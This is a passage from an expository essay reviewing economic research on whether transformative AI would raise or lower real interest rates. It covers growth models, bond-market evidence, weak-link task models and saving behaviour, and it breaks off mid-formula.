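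The theory has also become more qualified. The post claimed that "every mainstream economic model" implied high rates. The November 2023 paper allowed for exceptions, such as when people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or when new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the latest version, from June 2026, still holds that fast growth and extinction risk both raise rates, but adds that greater uncertainty could lower them by making people save as a precaution.

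### Growth and interest rates in the past

Historical bond yields give the Ramsey rule some support. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The oldest of the four series begins in 1985, the countries' economies move together, and a 20-year period starting in 1990 shares 19 years with one starting in 1991, so the chart has far fewer independent cases than points. Populations also aged over these decades, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates.

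A second test uses surveys in which professional forecasters predict growth and inflation ten years ahead, in as many as 89 countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. Taken at face value, this means γ is about 0.5, and raising expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about four points to real rates.

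A jump of eight points in expected growth is far larger than any in the data. The main estimates leave out every case in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between one survey and the next, because Chow and colleagues feared that outliers would distort the result. Putting those cases back doesn't reverse the direction of the effect. Changes in expected growth also account for no more than a tenth of the changes in interest rates, so other forces usually matter more.

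Some studies find a weak link between growth and interest rates, or even a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi cite Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) among them. They attribute the difference to the data, because the earlier studies use short-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. There are good reasons to think that such choices matter:

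- When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a while. High short-term rates can therefore accompany low growth even if high expected growth raises long-term rates.
- Anyone who calculates a real rate from an ordinary bond has to guess what inflation investors expected. Many studies extrapolate from past inflation. In September 2023 the simplest version of this method would have predicted US inflation of 3.7% over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of a full point can easily hide the effect of a small change in expected growth.
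- Old government bonds were risky. Schmelzing's historical series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders probably feared that governments would not repay them.

Chow and colleagues make a strong case for preferring inflation-linked bonds, which avoid the second problem. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades, and the longer record is harder to reconcile with the Ramsey rule. Schmelzing finds that real rates declined steadily over several centuries, even though growth rose from almost nothing to about 2% a year. Chow and colleagues suggest that rates fell because governments became safer borrowers and people became more patient. This may well be true, but it means that other forces outweighed the effect of two points of growth. They would have to be much stronger to outweigh the eight or more points that a country of geniuses might add.

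Correlations also can't prove that expected growth causes higher rates. As of November 2023, Chow and colleagues planned to test this with patent announcements, which can raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to the bond market, but they had not finished the work. On the evidence so far, higher expected growth probably raises long-term real rates, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

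### A race to own the AI workers

In the arguments so far, rates rise because people save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a situation in which rates rise even though people save more.

When an AI system takes over a driver's or a lawyer's job, the wages for that job go to whoever controls the system. Maresca assumes that richer households will control more of these systems. In his main case, a household that owns 10% more capital than another when transformative AI arrives permanently gets 10% more AI labour. People therefore have a strong reason to build up capital beforehand.

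Owning a machine now brings both the machine's earnings and a chance of receiving AI workers. Suppose a machine earns 4% a year, and there is a 5% chance this year that its owner will receive AI workers worth as much as the machine. That chance adds about 5% to the expected return, so someone who lends her money instead of buying the machine will ask for about 9% in interest. As households rush to buy machines, the machines earn less, but interest rates stay high because the chance of receiving AI workers is still valuable.

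Maresca calculates that one-year interest rates would rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% if AI labour were shared equally. He takes the arrival date from forecasts by Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year afterwards. Everyone consumes less to get ahead of others, but nobody gains an advantage because everyone does the same.

The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household's gain is another's loss. The case for fast growth assumes instead that firms can keep building more AI workers, which would give households less reason to compete for the first ones. The second is that only capital gives a household a claim on AI labour. If bonds did too, lenders would not need compensation for giving up that claim, and the extra interest would disappear. In practice, someone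 who owns Treasury bonds could sell them to buy shares in an AI company, though perhaps not at a good price once everyone knew that AI labour was coming.

Short-term real rates are far below 10% today. This could be because, as Maresca notes, the forecasts he uses come from people who follow AI closely, while most households probably expect life to go on as before. He has since built a model in which AI could push the risk-free rate close to zero while growth rises to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

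### Could anyone profit from knowing better?

Markets are good at gathering information because people who spot a mistake can make money by correcting it. A trader who thinks yields are too low can sell government bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If yields rise, bond prices fall and the trader profits. Chow and colleagues roughly calculate that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term yields would have cut the value of US Treasury bonds by about $1 trillion in 2023.

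But perhaps traders who expect transformative AI have no reason to make this bet. If AI kills everyone, they won't be alive to collect their winnings, and if it makes everyone rich, they will hardly need the money. Low yields would then be weak evidence about what traders expect.

Chow and colleagues reply that the trader only needs to wait until other investors start to expect transformative AI, because bond prices will fall then, perhaps years before anything dramatic happens. Someone who rejects the bet would have to believe both that AI will go from harmless to deadly almost overnight and that investors won't notice until it is too late. Chow and colleagues add that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had said publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

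They also suggest a way to gain even if investors never change their minds. Someone who expects extinction or great wealth can borrow now at a low fixed rate and spend the money while it still matters. She could pay for a holiday or, as they would prefer, for AI safety research.

The reply is persuasive that a profit is possible, but weaker as an argument that traders would have corrected a mistake. Chow and colleagues concede that short sellers can lose money if yields fall first, and may have to give up before they are proved right. For example, a fund manager who expects AI to transform the economy in 2035 could lose her clients by 2029. Borrowing to spend is also less attractive in practice than in theory, because few households can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate.

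These obstacles matter less the sooner investors expect the change. A trader who is confident that yields will jump within two or three years can wait that long, and so can her clients. Low yields are therefore better evidence that wealthy investors don't expect fast growth very soon than that they don't expect it in 20 years.

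## The case that scarce inputs would keep growth modest

Investors could believe the geniuses will arrive and still expect fairly ordinary growth, because the economy might run short of something the geniuses can't supply. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to such "weak links" in production. Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. A single faulty seal destroyed the shuttle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

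### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose output depends on many tasks, such as writing software, driving lorries and nursing patients. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or above, unlimited software would make output unlimited even if the amount of nursing stayed the same. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones put a ceiling on output.

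The usual formula is

*Y*^(−*p*) = *a*₁*Y*₁^(−*p*) + *a*₂*Y*₂^(−*p*) + …, with *p* = (1 − σ)/σ.

*Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task that people or machines do, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure each task's importance. When σ is 0.5, *p* is 1, and the tasks add up like the legs of a journey. If a traveller spends half her time on a train and half on a bus, an infinitely fast train would only double her average speed, because she still has to take the bus.

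Now suppose that the tasks on which the economy spends a share *s* of its income become infinitely productive, while the workers and machines doing everything else stay where they are. Output rises to

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

times its old level. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this to software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy only 2% richer. If half the economy became infinitely productive, output would double, which is 4.7% a year over 15 years.

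But infinitely productive tasks no longer need anyone to do them. The workers and machines they used to occupy can move to the remaining tasks and increase the inputs there by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Multiplying the two factors gives

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Automating half the economy now multiplies output by four, equivalent to growth of 9.7% a year over 15 years. The table shows output under each formula as a multiple of its old level.

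| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Do freed workers and machines move? | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 2% | Yes | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| One third | No | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One third | Yes | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Half | No | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Half | Yes | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | No | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 90% | Yes | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

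Growth of 10% a year for 15 years would multiply income by 4.2. Whether AI could raise income that much depends on σ, on how much of the economy it automates, and on whether the freed workers and machines are put to other uses. People who agree about how intelligent the geniuses would be can still disagree about all three.

Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, output would rise by less than 20%. If σ were 0.75 and everyone could change jobs, the same automation would multiply output by five.

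The second formula also explains some of the large numbers in the case for fast growth. With σ at 0.5, it gives Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold gain from automating nine tenths of tasks. If workers and machines stayed put, that gain would be tenfold, and the eightfold gain in their more cautious example would be a doubling.

Over 15 years, many workers and much equipment seem likely to shift between industries, since people retrain and firms replace most of their equipment. But a redundant programmer may make a poor nurse, and a data centre can't be turned into a hospital. Jones and Tonetti's software example assumes that workers and machines stay where they are, while their full model lets them move, so the example understates the full model's gains.

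### Why cheap things count for less

Making cognitive work infinitely productive might raise output only slightly more than making it ten times as productive. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and other work is 0.5, and nobody changes jobs, the tenfold improvement raises output by 43% and the infinite one by 50%. So if AI can do only cognitive work, having 50 million geniuses rather than 5 million may add little to output.

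Most of the gain comes early because people spend less on what becomes cheap. After the tenfold improvement, cognitive work would account for only about 5% of spending, even though people would use more of it. A second tenfold improvement would then add less than 5% to output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Farming is the classic case. GDP growth is roughly the average of each industry's growth, weighted by spending, so the slow industries count for more and more.

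Computers are a more recent example. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers do a huge number of tasks but make up a small part of the economy because they do those tasks so cheaply. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently.

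This supports the view that σ is below 1, but computers' share of income has fallen surprisingly little. If σ were 0.3 and computers only went on doing the same jobs, a tenfold rise in computing relative to the rest of output would cut their share by more than 99%. Computers must have taken over new jobs almost as fast as they got cheaper at the old ones.

### Automation without faster growth

Machines have been taking over work since the Industrial Revolution, yet US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. The simplest models of automation imply that growth should have risen permanently each time machines took over more work. They also imply that capital's share of income should have risen, but it was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century.

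*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes two opposing effects of automation on income shares. When machines take over another task, their owners earn a larger share of income. As machines become more plentiful, what they make gets cheaper, which lowers that share. If the two effects balance, growth and income shares stay constant while the kind of work people do changes completely.

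In the main example, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income. The few tasks they still do are essential and hard to speed up, which makes those tasks expensive.

Growth in this example comes from concentrating the workforce on fewer and fewer tasks. If investment keeps up and technology doesn't improve in any other way, long-run growth per person is

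fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ).

If σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% annual growth. For 10% growth, firms would have to automate 5% of the remaining tasks each year, and after 15 years machines would be doing a little over half of what people do today. If σ is 0.3, firms would have to automate 7% each year, and machines would be doing about two thirds after 15 years.

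Aghion and colleagues show that weak links in research can also prevent explosive growth. As Jones puts it in later work, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### Measuring the weak links

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their account, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than the worker. The switch itself saves almost nothing, because the two cost about the same at that point. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves much faster than a person would have.

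They estimate that between 1950 and 2023 machines in US private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Productivity, meaning output beyond what extra workers and machines can explain, grew by 1.2% a year over that period. The owners of machines earned about 35% of income, so the faster improvement in machines added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 percentage points, to yearly productivity growth. Everything else combined, including people getting better at their jobs, slightly reduced it.

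The Baumol effect is very strong in these data. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The machines would have kept getting better at a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks would have made up a shrinking share of the economy.

These estimates depend heavily on answers from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. Its answers imply that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with firms automating about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true pace was half that, the estimate of machines' yearly advantage over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic".

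Their choice of σ has a firmer basis. The studies they cite mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. Firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves. The measured elasticity is therefore an upper limit for σ. That limit justifies a value below 1, but it doesn't settle whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5, and the table shows how much the difference matters.

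### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti project growth by adding the feedback loop from the case for fast growth, in which output funds research and research improves machines. In their model, however, weak links slow the loop. They simulate the economy under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | Machines improve at their past average pace | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
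|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The second column shows that weak links don't guarantee modest growth, because rapid improvement in machines can outweigh a pessimistic assumption about substitution. Even with σ at 0.3, growth approaches double digits within 15 years if machines of every kind improve as quickly as computers have. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise this projection, and the highest growth rate he labels on the path is 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a later version of the paper, gives that figure for 2040. That version uses an even lower σ of 0.2.

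However, the fast projection starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, roughly twice the US rate since then. If a boom of this kind is coming, it will have to start later than in the model. For the slow projection, Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19% in January 2026, compared with 13% in the March version.

In the slow projection, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but falls to 0.5% a year if people keep their 3%, because it then depends on how quickly people get better at those tasks. If the human share of tasks instead shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth climbs extremely slowly towards 19% a year.

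Even so, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that launched them.

Earlier estimates were mostly lower, but they predate today's systems. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) compared AI with past technological revolutions and expected it to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points.

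### Five things that have to go right

Moll and Imas give the fullest statement of the case against double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that AI's exploding abilities would produce such growth only if five assumptions all held:

1. Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
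4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first two correspond closely to the task model. If AI automates only office work, *s* stays at about a third. If people then spend their savings on things that machines can't make, the Baumol effect dominates. These could be goods that need scarce physical inputs, jobs too messy to automate, or what Moll and Imas call relational goods, whose value depends on the person providing them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects such services to take a growing share of spending, and compares the change to the movement of 40% of American workers off farms.

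This also explains why Moll and Imas object to picturing AI as a wave of new workers. An immigrant can become a plumber if programming gets crowded, but an AI system without a body can't.

The fourth assumption gets less attention elsewhere, though Jones makes a similar point. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because most of them have to improve before output rises much, but they may make the harms arrive sooner because an attacker needs to break only one.

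Moll and Imas probably go too far in requiring all five. Suppose machines take over half the economy in 15 years, σ is 0.5, and the freed workers find other jobs. Automation then adds 9.7% a year to growth and ordinary progress adds 2%, for a total of about 12% without an explosion in research. Growth would fall back once the automation stopped, but only after 15 years in double digits. The list is more useful as a set of ways a boom could fail, and the first two are serious enough to make failure likely.

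A simple calculation roughly reproduces Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% growth, which they present as a reasonable guess with enormous uncertainty. If a country of geniuses did all cognitive work in the United States, σ were 0.5 and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by half. Spread over 15 years and added to ordinary growth of 2%, that increase would give growth of 4.8% a year.

They add that even Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They suspect that so many people in AI expect faster growth because they generalise from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed most of the work. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether those people are right about growth.

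### Could the weak links disappear?

One reply is that σ is higher in the long run, because people find ways around whatever is scarce. For example, a restaurant that can't find waiters may let its customers order by phone. Jones and Tonetti agree that capital and labour become easier to substitute when firms can choose which tasks to automate, but their projections already include this, and growth is still slow in one of them.

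Some evidence also suggests that substitution gets harder as automation spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms' use of computer vision, including the fixed cost of training a system for each task. In the model, automation reaches 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, by 2035. As it spreads, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. If other kinds of AI follow the same pattern, early successes will lead people to underestimate the difficulty of later automation.

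Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* uses a different model and reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated roughly 50–70%. These results are hard to reconcile with the slow projection, but they are growth rates at a particular moment. In the task model, automating 30% of the economy with σ at 0.5 at most doubles output, which would take less than four years at 20% growth. For the boom to last longer, it would need a steady supply of newly automated tasks or another source of growth, such as rapid investment.

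The strongest reply, which Jones and Tonetti themselves acknowledge, is that growth explodes in the task model once no tasks are left for people. Without human weak links, output grows in proportion to the stock of machines. Bayesian Investor accepts most of their framework but expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

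That is almost right. If energy became the scarce input, for example, σ would still determine how much the shortage hurt. But investment would gradually relieve a shortage of energy, unlike a shortage of people, because firms can build more power stations. It would relieve a shortage of land or minerals less easily. The argument is weaker on when machines will be able to do physical work. Bayesian Investor extends AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks to physical work, and claims that robotics now needs mainly more data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring an old building and caring for a confused patient at night among the jobs that may need people for decades. The two sides differ by a decade or more about when a machine will do those jobs as well as a person.

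Machines might not have to do every job to keep growth from slowing. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which is not. If professional sport is supplementary, it can remain a human job without slowing the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's model treats every task as a bottleneck, so even a small group of permanently human jobs eventually slows growth to the pace at which people get better at them. This assumption may be too strict for sport, but it is more plausible for electrical work, because new factories and data centres need wiring.

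### What modest growth would mean for interest rates

Modest growth would still raise real interest rates, but by much less than a boom would. Chow and colleagues' survey evidence suggests that each extra point of expected growth adds about half a point to rates. If growth rose from 2% to 4.7%, short-term real rates would rise by about 1.4 points. If γ were 1, meaning that people's dislike of uneven consumption had a stronger effect on rates, they would rise by 2.7 points.

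If the faster growth ended after 15 years, the yield on a 30-year bond would rise less, by 0.7 to 1.4 points, because it depends on average interest rates over all 30 years. Thirty-year yields have risen by 1.6 points since the end of 2022, for several reasons, so they could already include an effect of this size. In Jones and Tonetti's slow projection, growth is only half a point higher even in 2075, and the effect on today's yields would be too small to detect. In their fast projection, rates would be four to eight points higher by 2040.

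Someone who expects the geniuses to arrive in 2028 and run into weak links could therefore buy a 30-year bond at about 3% without contradicting herself. The purchase would be harder to justify if γ were 2, because growth of 4.7% would then add more than five points to short-term rates for as long as it lasted. Nothing in the task model would push rates below where they started, unless AI also made people save more or firms borrow less.

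## Why real interest rates could stay low, with or without fast growth

AI could keep real interest rates low if it made people save more or firms borrow less. Economists have described several ways this could happen, some with slow growth and others during a boom.

### Abundant machines and scarce genius

*Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* (Benzell and Brynjolfsson, 2019) contains the closest model to a world of brilliant machines, slow growth and low interest rates. The paper tries to explain why US interest rates and typical wages had stagnated or fallen since the 1980s while computers improved a million-fold.

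If an economy uses only capital and labour, and markets are competitive, this can't happen. Better technology raises output, and the extra income has to go to workers or to the owners of capital. If robots replace workers, firms compete for loans to buy robots, and interest rates rise.

Benzell and Brynjolfsson therefore add a third input that nobody can easily produce more of, which they call genius. They mainly mean the rare ability to find a good idea and build a business on it, but any input that is hard to expand would count, such as a firm's hard-won know-how or its control of a dominant social network.

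In the model, capital and labour combine into ordinary production, which in turn needs genius to be useful. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between ordinary production and genius. Better software lets each machine produce more, but the price of ordinary production falls because there isn't enough genius to go with it. If the software helps capital and labour equally, the lower price wins, and both wages and interest rates fall, when

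σ < genius's share of income.

Suppose genius earns half of all income and σ is one third, the value that Benzell and Brynjolfsson found to fit US data since 1985. Let $100 of capital earn $11 a year, of which $6 goes on wear and tear. With the number of workers and machines unchanged, the model gives these results:

| | Output | Yearly earnings of $100 of capital | After wear and tear |
|---|---|---|---|
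| At the start | 100 | $11 | $5 |
| Ordinary production becomes twice as productive | 126 | $5.60 | –$0.40 |
| Genius doubles as well | 200 | $22 | $16 |
| Genius becomes unlimited | 283 | $62 | $56 |

The first improvement halves both wages and the earnings of capital, since the two move in proportion, while the income of genius doubles. Output would also grow slowly, by 1.6% a year if the improvement took 15 years.

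Only the last two rows resemble Amodei's scenario, and there the result reverses. Benzell and Brynjolfsson calculate that 10% more genius would raise output by 2.4%, and wages and the interest rate by 4.9% each, so an interest rate of 3% would become about 3.15%. They also show that if firms could create genius at a fixed cost, automation would have to raise interest rates. Firms would build geniuses until a dollar spent on one earned as much as a dollar spent on a machine, and automation would increase both returns. A data centre full of AI geniuses is about as close to genius at a fixed cost as anyone could get.

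So for rates to stay low, another scarce input has to replace genius and earn a share of income larger than σ. Natural resources earn less than 5% today, which is far too little. Physical work is a better candidate. If wages are two thirds of GDP and cognitive work earns one third, physical work earns roughly the other third, which is just enough if σ is 0.3 but too little if it is 0.5. Its share would rise as AI made everything else cheaper, so low rates would become more likely over time. But electricians and nurses would then get richer, whereas ordinary wages fall in the original model.

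Even with a suitable scarce input, rates might not stay low. When machines earn less than savers require, firms stop replacing them, and the return on machines recovers as they become scarcer. Benzell and Brynjolfsson rule this out in their simulations by assuming that households always save the same fraction of their income. If the scarce input is something like land or a patent, savers could also buy it, but they would then have less to lend to firms, and interest rates would be higher.

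The historical evidence for the model is also weaker than it looks. Genius's share of US corporate income rose from 6.7% in 1984 to 31.4% in 2006, but this figure is mostly a remainder. It combines the pay of the top 3% of earners with whatever profit is left after a normal return on capital, which Benzell and Brynjolfsson calculate from bond yields. If yields fell for a reason unrelated to genius, such as an ageing population, the measured share would still rise.

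### Whose consumption sets the price of a safe bond

The Ramsey rule, *r* = ρ + γ*g*, assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If AI made owners rich and workers poor, real interest rates would depend on consumption growth among the people who buy bonds. If γ is 1 and impatience (ρ) is 1%, a worker who expects to consume 1% less each year is willing to lend at a real rate of about zero, however fast the economy grows.

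In Maresca's 2026 model, growth reaches 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall only slightly at all maturities, so someone watching the bond market might not notice the change.

The Blockworks newsletter article *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation. Workers who depend on wages and can't invest in risky assets have no way to own the machines that are replacing them. They save more in what he calls a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and because they put those savings into safe assets, the safe rate falls. Shareholders collect the gains from AI but also bear the risk.

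Shareholders who can borrow the workers' savings at 0% and earn 20% from an AI company have a strong reason to do so, and if enough of them did, the safe rate would rise. The gap can last only if shareholders already carry so much risk that they don't want more, or if nobody will lend to them. Households that own no shares also tend to have little to save, and the pension funds and insurers that buy government bonds are free to buy shares. The model shows that very fast growth can coexist with a very low safe rate, but only with a severe split between two kinds of saver. Maresca says that this model and his earlier one, which had interest rates of 10–16%, "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

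Wachter and Wachter (2026) reach a less extreme and perhaps more believable result in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They infer from investment data that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with substantial risk. The safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three. They assume the same preference for smooth consumption as γ = 1, so the safe rate would rise by about five points if the growth were certain. The rise is probably smaller because growth arrives in uncertain leaps. Investors don't know whether a leap will come, so they accept a low yield on safe bonds, which are worth much more to them if it doesn't.

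### Fear of losing a job

Even people who can invest in the stock market may save more because they are worried. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when new tools made most workers more productive and incomes rose widely. Share prices now suggest that the gains from AI will go to fewer people, which gives other households a reason to save.

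This precautionary saving can have a large effect because people give a lot of weight to bad outcomes. Take a worker who will consume 4% more next year if she keeps her job, but has a 3% chance of losing it to AI and having to halve her spending. On average, her consumption grows by 2.4%. The table shows the interest rate at which she would not want to save more or borrow, with impatience at 1%.

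| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.4% is certain | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Same average growth, with a 3% chance of spending half as much | 1.7% | –0.7% |

A small risk of disaster can thus offset the effect of several percentage points of growth on interest rates. But only people who can afford to save will act on that risk, and it will lower rates only if they fear losing their jobs more than they did before AI. Unemployment insurance would reduce the effect, and so would the layoffs themselves, because people who have lost their jobs spend their savings. Fear of job loss therefore explains low rates better in the years before AI displaces workers than afterwards.

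Growth could be fast or slow in the meantime. If people save more and firms don't invest the money, total spending falls. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) describes a related path to low growth, in which the economy slumps because automation shifts income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn.

### Owners who save more as they get richer

Rates could also fall because the people who gain from AI don't spend their gains. In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, workers own nothing and spend their wages, while capital owners enjoy being wealthy for its own sake. The richer they get, the lower the return they will accept. Once the economy has stopped growing, the real interest rate is

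*r* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*).

*W* is the owners' wealth, and θ measures how much they value it. If ρ is 4% and θ*W* is 1, the interest rate is 2%. The rate falls to 1.3% if the owners' wealth doubles and to 0.8% if it quadruples.

In the model, the economy can settle in a state with little AI or in a richer one with a great deal of AI and a lower interest rate. If investors price AI companies correctly, the economy never moves from the first state to the second. Excessive optimism can move it there, because high share prices lead firms to build more data centres and other capital. If firms have built enough by the time the optimism fades, share prices fall but the economy stays in the richer state. Otherwise, it returns to the state with little AI.

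In Caballero's model, interest rates rise during the boom because firms want to invest. The Ramsey effect also still applies, so each point of growth in the owners' consumption adds a point to the rate. Rates become low only after limits on data, power or firms' capacity to use AI have stopped the expansion. The model therefore supports low interest rates in a very rich economy, but not in one growing at 10% a year.

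Wages never fall in this model. Firms install ordinary machines alongside AI workers, so the number of machines per worker, human or artificial, doesn't decline. But human workers receive a smaller share of income, because the AI workers' earnings go to their owners.

Caballero's argument depends on the owners' love of wealth. If θ is zero, the interest rate returns to ρ no matter how rich they are. He relies on work by the economist Ludwig Straub, in which richer households spend less of each extra dollar. But Benzell and Brynjolfsson describe models that assume the opposite, with young workers saving part of their wages for retirement and older people living off their capital. In these models, a shift of income from wages to profits reduces total saving and raises interest rates. The size of Caballero's effect is also unknown, since he chose his numbers to illustrate the argument, not to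 match the US economy.

### Government debt that becomes safer

Treasury yields could fall even if saving doesn't change, because a government repays its debts out of future taxes and a richer country pays more tax. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that anyone who owns Treasury bonds is betting on productivity growth.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but spend only $43 billion less on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. Spending would fall so little because health spending depends mostly on the number of old people, and pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue more than spending, so most of the extra tax would improve the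 budget balance. If growth were half a percentage point higher each year, federal debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that even 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the $32 trillion debt and cut yields on ordinary Treasuries by about 0.7 percentage points. They assume real short-term rates still rise with growth, but yields fall because investors expect less inflation, ask for a smaller term premium, and pay more for the convenience of an asset they can easily sell. About 40% of the fall comes from lower expected inflation, which doesn't reduce the real yield.

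Evidence from the bond market suggests a much smaller effect. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2025) examines how yields react to official cost estimates for new laws. A lasting deficit increase of 1% of GDP raised the 10-year yield by less than 0.07 percentage points. If 0.1 points of extra growth improves the debt a fifth as much as 0.5 points does, it saves roughly 0.3% of GDP a year, which would lower yields by about 0.02 points instead of 0.7. The reaction to emergency spending was three times as strong, but even that would imply a fall of only about 0.06 points.

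Congress could also give the money away, as it did when the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. And if AI moved income from wages to profits, the government would collect less payroll tax and might have to support people who had lost their jobs. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines how combinations of faster productivity growth, job displacement and a higher capital share would affect federal debt.

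Better public finances can lower interest rates by at most the extra return that investors now demand because of the government's debts, perhaps a percentage point or two. The Ramsey effect, through which faster growth raises rates, has no such limit, so it would outweigh the fiscal effect if growth reached 10%.

### When the future has better things to buy

The usual argument for high rates assumes that people value an extra dollar less when they are richer. The economics writer Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also changes what a dollar can buy. Someone who expects an effective treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2035 may start saving for it now, even if she expects to be much richer by then.

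This is plausible for goods that don't exist yet. For better versions of existing goods, it depends on γ. Suppose that prices stay the same while quality improves by *q* a year, and that official statistics miss the improvement. Each future dollar then buys more, which encourages saving, but people are also better off, which discourages it. The Ramsey rule becomes approximately

*r* = ρ + γ(*g* + *q*) − *q*,

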